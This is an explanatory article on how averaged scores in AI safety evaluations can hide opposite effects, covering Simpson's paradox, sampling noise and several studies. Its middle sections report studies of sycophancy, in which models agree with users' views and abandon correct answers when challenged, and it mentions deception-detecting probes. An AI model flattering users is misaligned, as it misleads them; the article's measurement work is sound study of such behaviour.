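# How averages over inputs can hide opposite behaviour in alignment measurements

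## What an average over inputs measures

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as the people who build and use it intend. To measure this, researchers run the system on a large set of inputs, usually written prompts and sometimes whole simulated conversations. They score its behaviour on each input and take the mean. Developers publish the mean in their safety reports and compare it with the previous model's. But very different patterns of behaviour can have the same mean. If a new version of a system is safer than the old one on half of the inputs and less safe on the other half, the two versions may have the same mean score.

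Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, contains a typical measurement. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm. Without a system prompt (instructions a product places before the conversation), this harmless response rate was 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Each figure combines results across topics such as drugs, weapons and eating disorders, and across languages including English, Hindi and Korean.

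### Scores and the instruments that produce them

Let the score on an input x be s(x). For the harmless response rate, s(x) is 1 if the response was harmless and 0 otherwise. The mean over a test set of N inputs is the sum of their scores divided by N. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposes treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The test set mean then estimates the population mean, and its standard error indicates how far off that estimate is likely to be.

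Evaluation scores like this one are the most familiar instrument. Three others also depend on averages.

Developers train a reward model to score responses as people would, then use it to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. Its accuracy is usually the share of response pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Researchers also average its raw scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares mean scores across languages for four reward models and several prompted judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed to grade. For each, the mean differed between languages by more than chance would explain.

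A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as deception, from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Its builders report the share of labelled examples it classifies correctly. Anthropic lists real-time probes among the safeguards it applies to models in production.

An attribution map assigns credit for a particular output to each part of a model or of its input. Researchers often average these maps over many examples to describe how a model does a task in general. Anthropic experimented with a related tool, the attribution graph, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

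### Per-input effects

Most uses of these instruments involve a comparison. Someone swaps one model for another, retrains it, or adds text to the prompt, and wants to know what difference that made. The per-input effect Δ(x) is the change in the score on one particular input:

Δ(x) = s(x) after the change − s(x) before the change

The mean effect is the average of Δ(x) over the test set. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) uses this definition to study how irrelevant text placed before a question affects a model's accuracy. For each question x, Δ(x) is the model's probability of answering correctly with irrelevant text in front, averaged over several texts, minus its probability of answering correctly without any. Δ(x) lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that the texts lowered the probability of a correct answer on average.

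If the inputs stay the same, the mean effect is the difference between the two means, so a reader can often calculate it from published figures. The system prompt of Anthropic's claude.ai product raised Fable 5.1's harmless response rate from 94.67% to 99.53%, a mean effect of +4.86 percentage points. It raised Opus 5's rate from 96.34% to 98.54%, a mean effect of +2.20 points.

These figures do not give the effect on any single prompt, though they limit it a little. After the change, Fable 5.1 failed on only 0.47% of prompts, so any harm the system prompt did on some inputs can lower the average by at most 0.47 points. A mean near the top of its scale leaves little room for hidden losses overall, though losses could still be large within a small group of prompts. A mean near the middle of the scale leaves room for much larger hidden losses overall.

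### Subpopulations and the mix

A subpopulation is a subset of inputs that share some property, such as prompts in Hindi or prompts about illegal drugs. Researchers may name it in advance or discover it from the data. Its share w is the fraction of the test set that it makes up, and the shares of all the subpopulations together are the mix. If the subpopulations do not overlap and between them cover the whole test set, the shares sum to 1 and

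mean effect = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ

where Δ₁ is the mean effect within the first subpopulation, and so on. The same formula holds for plain scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) derives it for recovery rates among men and women in a medical trial and notes a consequence: the overall rate always lies between the lowest and the highest subpopulation rate. How far apart those two are is another matter, and the overall rate does not settle it.

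Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, half of them asking for medical advice and half for legal advice, and a model gives a safe answer 70% of the time on both. After retraining, it gives a safe answer 90% of the time on the medical prompts and 50% on the legal ones. The effects are +20 and −20 points, and the mean effect is

0.5 × (+20) + 0.5 × (−20) = 0

The safety score was 70% and is still 70%.

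An error bar does not reveal these opposite effects. Miller recommends computing the standard error of a comparison from the question-by-question differences, by dividing their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. Here that gives 20/√1000, or about 0.63 points. An evaluator who knew every prompt's true probability would report a mean effect of zero, give or take 1.2 points, and might well conclude that the retraining had changed nothing. The standard error describes how much the mean would move if new prompts were drawn from the same population. Refinements of it improve the estimate of that uncertainty, but they do not check for opposite effects either. Miller's clustered standard error, for questions that come in related groups, widened the error bar on a set of translated mathematics problems from 0.86 to 1.62 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language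 Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models at once.

The average change of zero in the example also depends on the even split of prompts. If 70% of the prompts were medical, the same retraining would raise the average by 8 points, and if only 30% were, it would lower the average by 8 points.

Test designers choose the mix of inputs, and they seldom have a way to match it to real use. For its automated behavioural audit, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, a second model probed the first using scenarios from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100. A judge model then scored every transcript on several dozen dimensions, whatever its subject. Even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content, so adding more finance scenarios would lower the average on that dimension without any change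 in the model. Anthropic warns that some of the absolute values "reflect the distribution of seed scenarios" and considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. It also notes that most sessions were in English. If a model misbehaves more readily in other languages, that would change the average only slightly, because those languages make up a small share of the sessions.

### Differences in size, in sign and by chance

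Heterogeneity means real differences between inputs in a score or an effect. People use the word loosely for several situations that call for different responses. In each row below, the test set has two equal halves and the mean effect is +10 points.

| True situation | Effect on first half | Effect on second half | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heterogeneity | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Effects differ in size | +18 | +2 | +10 |
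| Effects differ in sign | +30 | −10 | +10 |

When effects differ only in size, the mean has the right direction for everyone and the wrong magnitude for most. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 looks like this. Anthropic traced the majority of the 1.67 points to requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 policy areas had equal shares, a majority of that gap would correspond to a drop of more than 13 points in the one area. (The drop needs some care in reading: the grading was deliberately conservative, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use while still giving procedural detail.)

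A difference in sign is more serious, because a change that looks like an improvement then makes results worse for some inputs. This can happen even when the mean is clearly positive, as in the last row of the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in conversations of several turns, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Anthropic described its performance across the whole set of standard safety evaluations as "broadly comparable" to Opus 5's. An average over the conversation topics would have been hard to interpret anyway. In the Fable 5.1 evaluation, which used the same kind of test, each topic had its own grading rubric, and Anthropic advises against comparing scores across topics.

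Some inputs only appear to respond differently to a change, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Suppose a model answers safely with probability 0.5 on every prompt, and a change has no effect on it. An evaluator who samples one answer per prompt before the change and one after will see about a quarter of the prompts go from unsafe to safe, and another quarter from safe to unsafe. Sampling twenty answers per prompt before and after reduces this noise, but the apparent effect on each prompt still has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, almost as much as the real effects in the medical and legal example.

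For this reason s(x) is best understood as an expected value, the average score over all the answers the model might give to x. Miller writes each observed score as that expected value plus a random part with mean zero. The variance of the observed scores is then the variance of the expected values plus the average variance of the random part, and only the first of these is heterogeneity. In one of Miller's examples, scores are 0 or 1 and the true probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the expected values is 1/12 and the average variance of the random part is 1/6, so two thirds of the observed variance comes from sampling, even though the probabilities vary widely.

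Sampling noise can make up an even larger share of the variance in effects. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied the same split to the differences between pairs of models on shared questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to real differences between questions was typically less than half of the standard error due to sampling. With one answer per question, real differences would therefore typically make up less than a fifth of the observed variance, and a researcher who compared two models question by question would mostly be reading noise.

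The remedy is to sample K answers per prompt, which shrinks the random part to 1/K of its size and leaves the heterogeneity unchanged. Wang points out that medicine has no equivalent, since doctors cannot undo a treatment and try it again on the same patient. An evaluator can rerun a model on an identical prompt as often as the budget allows, and so can measure Δ(x) for a single input, which a clinical trial can rarely do for a single person. Zhang and colleagues use the term "noise floor" for the apparent heterogeneity that sampling would produce if there were no real effect.

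Miller advises against removing the randomness from a model's answers by setting the sampling temperature to zero. At that setting the model always gives its most likely answer, so on a true/false test, a question it used to get right 51% of the time is always right, and one it used to get right 49% of the time is always wrong. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of the expected scores triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The results are repeatable, but the questions look more different from one another than they are at the temperature people actually use.

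### Averages over people and over models

Many scores start from human ratings, which adds a second average, taken over raters. If one person rates a response 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 and another rates it 0, the mean of 5 hides a disagreement about one piece of behaviour. If both people instead give 10 to the response to one prompt and 0 to the response to another, the mean is again 5, but the people agree and the behaviour differs between prompts. Comparing raters on the same response would reveal the disagreement, and comparing prompts would reveal the difference in behaviour. A dataset may contain both, and an analysis that averages the raters first can find only the difference in behaviour.

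Researchers also average over models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measures how cooperation varies with the size of the payoffs. Six of the ten pairwise correlations between the models' response curves were negative, so the pooled curve was flatter than the individual ones and resembled none of them. Opposite effects cancel here just as they do in an average over inputs. Reporting each model separately fixes this, but opposite effects within one model can still cancel.

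### How an average over inputs can mislead

Cancellation occurs when positive and negative per-input effects average to nearly zero. In a Simpson's reversal, a comparison has one direction in every subpopulation and the opposite direction in the pooled data. Mixing of levels occurs when one number combines within-prompt differences (among responses to the same prompt) with between-prompt differences (between the averages of different prompts). Selection is a problem when the average covers only inputs that passed a filter, and passing depends on how the system behaved. In a change of mix, the subpopulations' shares shift and move the mean, even if the score within each subpopulation stays the same.

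## Opposite effects that cancel in evaluation scores

Suppose a developer retrains a model, and the share of test prompts that it handles safely rises from 90% to 92%. Some prompts may have gone from unsafe to safe, and others from safe to unsafe. If G is the share of prompts gained in this way and L is the share lost, the two averages fix only the difference between them:

G − L = 2 points

The retraining may have produced the reported 2-point improvement by fixing 2% of the prompts and breaking none. It may also have fixed 10% and broken 8%, in which case results changed on 18% of the prompts but most of the gains and losses cancelled in the score.

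### What two averages leave open

These two cases are the extremes. A lost prompt is unsafe after the change, and only 8% of prompts are, so L cannot exceed 8%. (A lost prompt was also safe before the change, but that only limits L to 90%.) At the other end, L can be zero, because the average rose and nothing requires any losses. For any safe rates p₀ before the change and p₁ after it,

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ L ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

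If L is at its upper limit of 8%, the retrained model fails only on prompts that the old model handled safely. If both models fail on 50% of prompts, L can be anything from 0% to 50%.

These bounds treat each prompt as simply safe or unsafe. When a model answers partly at random, each prompt has a probability of getting a safe answer, and the limit of 8 points applies to the drops in that probability, averaged over the whole test set. The share of prompts that get worse can be much larger than 8%. For example, 40% of the prompts could fall from 100% safe to 80% while the other 60% rose from about 83% to 100%, and the overall average would still go from 90% to 92%.

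A reader who has only the averages can't learn more than these bounds. An evaluator can count the prompts that got worse, because a model, unlike a patient, can be tested on the same input under both conditions.

### Level accuracy and changed answers

Zhang and colleagues made paired measurements of this kind on eight models. They put meaningless text in front of exam questions, a change that ought to have had no effect. The text consisted of made-up words of three to eight random lower-case letters, with anything resembling common English removed. Each of the ten texts was 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read), or about 21,000 characters.

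The 1,690 questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) and SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers). Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. Step-by-step reasoning was off or at its lowest setting.

From the per-input effects Δ(x), the researchers computed two quantities besides the mean. Instability is the average size of the effects, ignoring their sign:

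instability = (|Δ(x₁)| + |Δ(x₂)| + … + |Δ(x_N)|) / N

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the worst-affected inputs. To compute it, one sorts the effects from the most negative to the most positive, takes the first m of them, and reverses the sign of their average:

worst-tail degradation = −(Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎) / m

Zhang and colleagues set m to a tenth of the questions. In the earlier example, where retraining made a model 20 points safer on medical prompts and 20 points less safe on legal ones, the mean effect is 0, but instability and worst-tail degradation are both 20 points.

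The table gives the results on two of the benchmarks, in percentage points. The figures for instability and the worst tenth have an estimate of the noise floor subtracted.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: mean effect | Instability | Loss in worst tenth | GPQA: mean effect | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
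| gpt-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The accuracy of gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro did not change overall, but it fell by almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Mistral-Large-3's accuracy fell by 3.0 points on GPQA as a whole and by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth (19 of the 190 questions). Those 19 questions alone would have lowered the average by about 5.3 points, so accuracy on the remaining questions must have gone up.

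The mean effect and the instability can be used to roughly separate gains from losses. The mean effect is the average gain minus the average loss, and the instability is their sum, so the average loss is half of (instability − mean effect). For gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the gains and losses are about 2.2 points each. For Mistral-Large-3 on the same benchmark, the losses are about 6.0 points and the gains about 2.4.

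The instability of gpt-oss-120b on GPQA is smaller than the size of its mean effect. This is arithmetically impossible for true effects, so the noise correction must have removed too much. A large instability also does not always indicate cancellation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an instability of 6.9 points on SimpleQA, but most of its changes were losses, so they showed up in its mean effect of −5.9 points.

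The instability figures may also understate how much a single text matters. Δ(x) is an average over ten texts, so if one text helped on a question and another hurt, their effects would cancel before instability was calculated.

Accuracy on most questions barely changed. The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change. Another model classified gpt-5.4's errors on questions where accuracy had shifted by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, calculation slips made up 61.6% of the new errors and 36.8% of the errors that the meaningless text had corrected. Answering a different question from the one posed accounted for 6.3% of the new errors and 21.1% of the corrected ones.

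#### Which questions change

The added text mostly caused different models to get different questions wrong, so an evaluator could not rely on one model's errors to choose which questions to test separately in another. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-input effects was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02.

Noise does not explain the weak correlation between models. When the researchers split each model's answers into two random halves, the effects measured in the two halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87, depending on the model. With measurements this reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. Each model therefore has its own fairly stable set of fragile questions, and a list of them for one model is close to useless for another.

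Even for a single model, the set changes with the kind of text. Zhang and colleagues also tried random web pages, random tokens, and earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the effects of different kinds of text on gpt-5.4 had an average correlation of 0.37. Length also matters, since the effects of a 10-token and a 10,000-token text correlated at only 0.08 for that model.

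Ambiguous wording, as judged by three other models, did not predict how added text would affect a question. A model's uncertainty was a somewhat better predictor. If a model answers a question correctly with probability s when there is no added text, its uncertainty is s(1 − s), which is largest at s = 0.5. Uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the squared effect and almost none with the effect's direction. An evaluator can therefore use uncertainty to find some of the questions where accuracy is likely to change, but not to predict where it will fall.

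Asking gpt-4.1 to reason step by step, which uses more computation at answer time, reduced its loss in the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Further training sometimes increased the loss in the worst tenth. On MMLU, an older version of the benchmark, the version of gemma-4-12B trained to follow instructions looks better than the base model by accuracy (78.5% compared with 58.5%) and by mean effect (−0.1 points compared with −0.5), but its loss in the worst tenth was larger (40.7 points compared with 24.5).

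The results above concern correctness rather than safety. They are strong evidence that one change can raise scores on some inputs and lower them on others by tens of points while barely changing the average. Three alignment studies also report opposite effects that cancel, though often across something other than inputs.

### Sycophancy under scaffolds

Companies often deploy a model inside a scaffold, which is software that breaks up its task, asks it to reason in steps or has another model check its work. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models from different companies in four set-ups: no scaffold, a loop of explicit reasoning steps, a second copy of the model criticising the first copy's draft, and "map-reduce", which splits a task into sub-tasks and merges the results. Every model answered the same 2,617 test cases in every set-up, for a total of 62,808 calls.

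Of these cases, 500 test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each, a user expresses a strong view and then asks the model for its own opinion. Without a scaffold, the models resisted the user's view 31.0% of the time. All three scaffolds raised this overall rate by 2.1 to 2.5 points. But under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 Maverick's rose by 18.8.

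Here the opposite effects cancel across models, but individual inputs changed too. Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points over 500 questions, so by the lower bound from the start of this section, it went from resisting the user to agreeing on at least 84 of them. The pooled result includes these changes, yet it looks like a small improvement.

It is less clear whether Opus 4.6 became more sycophantic in any deeper sense. The questions are multiple-choice, and map-reduce passed the answer options on to at most 4% of the worker sub-tasks. In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked questions with and without the options, and this change in format alone moved the share of resistant answers from Opus 4.6 from 42.1% to 75.0%. A measurement that sensitive to format could easily shift by 17 points for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. A Claude model also wrote the original questions, which is another reason to be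 cautious about a result for Claude.

The set-up with a critic had opposite effects on different benchmarks, each a subpopulation of inputs, and these effects cancelled in the overall score. Its safe rate over all four benchmarks was 72.2%, against 72.8% without a scaffold, and the two were equivalent to within 2 points in a formal test. But the rate rose from 83.1% to 87.4% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and by 2.1 points on sycophancy. Those two benchmarks make up half of the cases. For the total to fall by 0.6 points, the rate on the other half, which tests for social bias and for refusing the right requests, must have dropped by nearly 5 points on average. The equivalence test did not detect the cancellation because it compares only the overall means.

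The models' safety rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. In the smaller experiment, which covered five of the models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest multiple-choice score on social bias and the highest on sycophancy. Gringras estimated how reliably an average over the four benchmarks would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.000. This result is too uncertain to support Gringras's conclusion that no composite safety score deserves trust. Its confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.752, and the top of that range would be fairly good reliability. Four benchmarks are too few to show whether a common ranking exists.

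### A safety instruction in English and Japanese

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports that a safety instruction helped in one language and did harm in another. The experiment consisted of 150 simulated conversations, half in English and half in Japanese. In each, Llama 3.3 70B played all ten people in a residential facility where an authority figure applied increasing and partly sexual coercion. The number of people instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect the vulnerable ranged from zero to ten.

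The outcome was an index that software computed by matching keywords and punctuation:

index = z(private monologue) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Here z means that each rate is measured in standard deviations from its average, and a higher index is worse. Giving the instruction to all ten characters, instead of none, lowered the index in English by 1.84 standard deviations. In Japanese it raised the index by 0.77, with a wide confidence interval of 0.06 to 1.92. An average over the two languages would have looked like a moderate benefit.

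Fukui proposes that the instruction produced different kinds of protective speech in the two languages. In Japanese, about 89% of it appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where characters more often defended a particular person or suggested a change of procedure. The Japanese share was the same with and without the instruction, so on this account the instruction amplified a tendency the model already had in Japanese.

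Later experiments in the same paper narrow the finding considerably. The instruction lowered the index in eight of 16 languages. In the other eight, the overall slope was slightly positive but not distinguishable from zero, so for most of them the evidence shows that the instruction failed to help, not that it did harm. The difference between the two sets of languages came entirely from the monologue component, which counts text in parentheses or between asterisks. Sexual content and protective speech responded to the instruction similarly in both sets.

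Fukui also repeated the two-language comparison with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. In English the index fell for both, although the fall for Qwen could have been due to chance. In Japanese the instruction did not backfire in either model, and the estimates pointed slightly towards a benefit. The backfire in Japanese therefore appears to be specific to Llama 3.3. That conclusion is a little uncertain, because the instruction did not reliably increase protective speech in either new model, so it is hard to tell how far they followed it.

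In this experiment, the opposite effects occur in different languages and cancel when averaged, which is a reason to report results by language. Each data point is a whole group conversation in one scripted scenario, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether effects differ between the prompts of a varied test set.

### Political training and seven measures of sycophancy

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested whether adapting models to express the opinions of particular groups of Americans also changed how sycophantic they were. They adapted four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to each of 13 groups by three methods: a one-line description of the group in the prompt, fine-tuning on the group's preferred answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They compared each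 of the 156 resulting versions with its original model on seven measures of sycophancy, using test questions that did not mention the group.

One measure, validation, rates how warmly a model affirms people who described a conflict on Reddit and whom other users judged to be in the wrong. After DPO, validation rose in the models trained on Democrats' answers and fell by about as much in those trained on Republicans' answers, so the average change across the two groups would have been close to zero. The two training sets covered the same survey questions, with opposite answers preferred. The Republican decrease appeared in all four models and the Democratic increase in three.

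Cancellation also happens within a single trained model. The Democrat-trained models became more validating but less willing to accept the writer's account of the conflict. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the seven shifts for each version, the averages were typically half the size of the typical individual shift. In 9 of the 52 DPO versions, the average was under a quarter of a standard deviation, so an auditor who looked only at it would have recorded no change, even though at least one measure had moved by more than a full standard deviation.

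The factor of two is weak evidence for a systematic trade-off between different forms of sycophancy. If seven measures shifted independently, following a normal distribution centred on zero, their individual shifts would on average be √7, or about 2.6, times as large as the shift in their mean, so unrelated measures would cancel at least as much as these did. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the movement may be due to chance in training. The result is still a good argument against summarising sycophancy in one number.

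In this comparison, the opposite effects cancel across metrics. An averaged metric can stay the same even when training changes the responses to every input in the same way, for instance by making them all warmer and less evasive. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the effects of training differ between inputs.

Zhao and colleagues asked each model 1,000 factual questions, responded to every answer by saying they did not think it was right, and then asked for a final answer. For three of the four base models, accuracy rose after this challenge under all three methods, which makes the pressure look helpful. Averaged over the groups, however, between 7% and 16% of all questions went from a correct answer to an incorrect one. In one of the more extreme versions, an OLMo-3-7B model fine-tuned on the answers of college graduates, accuracy rose by 5.9 points because the model corrected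 252 wrong answers and abandoned 193 correct ones.

These are opposite effects on individual inputs, in a behaviour that alignment researchers care about. The models gave their most likely answer each time, so random sampling did not cause the reversals. However, choosing answers this way exaggerates small shifts in probability, and the models are small by current standards.

One measure in the same paper averages the change in accuracy over prompts in which the user hints at the right answer and prompts in which the user's hint is misleading. Agreeing with the user raises accuracy on the first kind and lowers it on the second. For Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning gave a lower, apparently better, score than the one-line prompt did (3.21 against 4.51), but misleading hints reduced accuracy more after fine-tuning (7.61 points against 4.41).

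### When cancelling changes do no harm

Someone could accept all of these measurements and still see no problem. If a student uses gpt-4.1 to answer practice questions, and irrelevant text makes it lose as many correct answers as it gains, the student is no worse off, because one wrong answer is about as bad as another. The average is the right measure in that case.

The argument can be made exact. Let c(x) be the cost of a failure on input x. A change in the system then alters the expected cost per input by

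−(mean of c × mean of Δ + covariance of c and Δ)

The covariance is zero if every failure is equally harmful, or if the harm varies but has no linear relation to the effects. In both cases, a mean effect of zero means no net harm, however large the instability. The results of Zhang and colleagues give this argument some support. The affected questions differed from model to model and were unrelated to ambiguity, and nothing in the results suggests that the losses fall on the questions where failure is most harmful.

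Their own concern is that models increasingly act as agents, where one changed answer can trigger an irreversible action or lead to further mistakes in later steps. If an agent deletes the wrong files in one task, a better answer in another task does not restore them. Safety tests also combine failures of very different severity. Anthropic's harmful requests, for example, range from disordered eating to biological weapons. In the example where the safe rate rises from 90% to 92%, suppose the retraining fixed 10% of the prompts and broke 8%. The retraining does net harm if failures on the broken prompts are, on average, more than 1.25 times as harmful as failures on the fixed ones.

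## Comparisons that reverse when groups are pooled

In most of the experiments on cancellation, both versions of a system answered the same inputs. Developers also compare systems that have handled different inputs, for example by counting unsafe responses in the traffic of two deployed models. In such a comparison, one model can have better overall results than the other even though it does worse on every kind of input.

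Suppose model A responds safely to 99% of ordinary requests and 80% of adversarial ones, which are written to provoke unsafe behaviour. For model B, the rates are 98% and 70%. Half of A's requests are adversarial, but only a tenth of B's are.

| Model | Safe on ordinary requests | Safe on adversarial requests | Adversarial share of traffic | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 80% | 50% | 89.5% |
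| B | 98% | 70% | 10% | 95.2% |

A is safer than B on both kinds of request, yet its overall rate is 5.7 points lower because more of its requests are adversarial. With B's traffic, which is 10% adversarial, A would score 97.1%, 1.9 points better than B. A's own traffic is 50% adversarial, which lowers its rate by 0.4 × (99 − 80) = 7.6 points and leaves it 5.7 points below B (1.9 − 7.6 = −5.7).

### Definition and conditions

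The comparison of A and B is a Simpson's reversal. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two systems' average scores in subpopulation i, and let uᵢ and vᵢ be that subpopulation's share of each system's inputs. A reversal occurs when

aᵢ > bᵢ for every i, but u₁a₁ + … + uₖaₖ < v₁b₁ + … + vₖbₖ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a slightly wider definition, which also covers ties in the pooled data or within the subpopulations.

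Karl Pearson described an effect of this kind in 1899, and George Udny Yule described another in 1903, in which two variables are unrelated within each group but correlated once the groups are combined. Edward Simpson discussed such tables in a short paper in 1951, and Colin Blyth introduced the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972. In Simpson's medical example, treated patients recovered more often than untreated ones among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). When men and women are pooled, the benefit disappears but does not reverse, because half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recovered. Real data from early in the Covid-19 pandemic show a full reversal, in which the fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

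A reversal requires that the two mixes differ, that the kind of input affects the score, and that the two systems' score ranges overlap. If A did better on adversarial requests than B did on ordinary ones, no pair of mixes could put B ahead. When the ranges overlap, some pair of mixes always can, and the difference between the mixes need not be extreme. If B's adversarial share stays at 10%, A falls behind once its own share passes 20%.

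Pavlides and Perlman simulated random tables and found reversals in at most about 3% of them. This figure is of limited use for deployed models, because people who write adversarial requests do not pick their targets at random.

### Why a fixed benchmark cannot show it

When both systems answer the same inputs and each input has the same weight for both, the two mixes are identical. Call the common shares w₁ to wₖ. Then

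overall A − overall B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

If A scores higher than B in every subpopulation, A also scores higher overall when both are weighted by the same shares, because the overall difference is a weighted average of the subpopulation differences, which are all positive. The mean score on a fixed benchmark therefore cannot show a Simpson's reversal, even if the benchmark's designer chooses an unrepresentative mix of inputs.

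The proof does not cover brackets with different signs, where the effects partly or wholly cancel and the choice of weights can decide which system ranks higher. The proof also assumes that every input counts for both systems. If an evaluator drops responses that a parser could not read, or otherwise filters the test set in a way that depends on the systems' behaviour, their mixes of inputs can differ again.

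Using the same inputs for both sides of a comparison prevents reversals in averages, but not in every statistic. Correlations can still reverse, including those between reward scores pooled over prompts. Odds ratios can keep their direction when pooled but fall outside the range of the group ratios. Suppose A succeeds on 90% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones, while B succeeds on 50% and 10%. A's odds of success are nine times B's in both groups. With equal numbers of easy and hard inputs, the overall success rates are 70% and 30%, and A's odds are only about 5.4 times B's. The pooled difference in success rates, by contrast, must lie within the range of the group differences when A and B are tested on the same inputs.

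### Where the mixes can differ

Comparisons based on live traffic are at obvious risk of this reversal. If customers choose which model to use, those with difficult or risky requests may prefer a particular one. The same problem arises when a company routes suspicious requests to its most heavily safeguarded model, which then receives the hardest cases and may have the worst record. Similarly, doctors raise the dose for patients who respond weakly to a drug, so higher doses can be associated with smaller effects in the pooled records.

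Even a randomised trial can go wrong if the proportion of users assigned to each version changes during the trial. Companies often release a new version to a small share of users and increase the share gradually, in case it has a serious fault. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, which draws on experiments at Microsoft, warns that this practice makes it easy to pick the wrong winner. Imagine a service with 10,000 requests a week, where someone publishes a new way to provoke unsafe answers at the end of the first week:

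| | Old model: requests | Old model: safe | New model: requests | New model: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 9,000 | 98% | 1,000 | 99% |
| Week 2 | 5,000 | 90% | 5,000 | 92% |
| Both weeks | 14,000 | 95.1% | 6,000 | 93.2% |

The new model is better in both weeks but worse overall because most of its requests came in the bad week. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) discusses the remedy of analysing only the final period. Here that would correctly show the new model as better, but it would discard the first week's data. Another option is to compare the models within each week and average the two differences.

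Comparisons over time have the same problem. A model's failure rate may rise over a year because attackers have improved, just as baseball batters can get better at hitting difficult pitches but strike out more often if pitchers throw more of them. The definitions of the groups can also change. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, although it fell within every band of school grades from A+ to C. Schools had started grading more generously, so the best students in each band moved up into the next one, which lowered the average of both. A safety team could see the opposite pattern if it started to label borderline requests as adversarial. The ordinary category would lose its hardest requests and the adversarial category would gain easier ones, so both safe rates could rise without any change in the model.

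### Which figure to trust

The pooled figures are the better guide in the SAT case, and the separate figures are better in the two-week trial. The most influential explanation for this difference is a causal one, mainly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On this view, which figures to use depends on whether the grouping variable is a common cause of the things being compared or a consequence of one of them.

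In Simpson's medical example, gender is a common cause because it influenced both who received the treatment and who recovered. The treatment could not change anyone's gender. The treated group contained a higher proportion of women, who recovered less often. The separate figures for men and women are therefore the ones to use, and they favour the treatment.

In other cases, the pooled comparison is the right one. Contraceptive pills promote thrombosis (blood clots) through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. Comparing users with non-users separately among pregnant women and among women who are not pregnant would leave out this protective effect. The pooled comparison includes it, and so gives the pill's net effect on thrombosis, provided that nothing else influences both pill use and thrombosis. You cannot tell from the table alone which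 comparison is right, because different causal structures can produce the same numbers.

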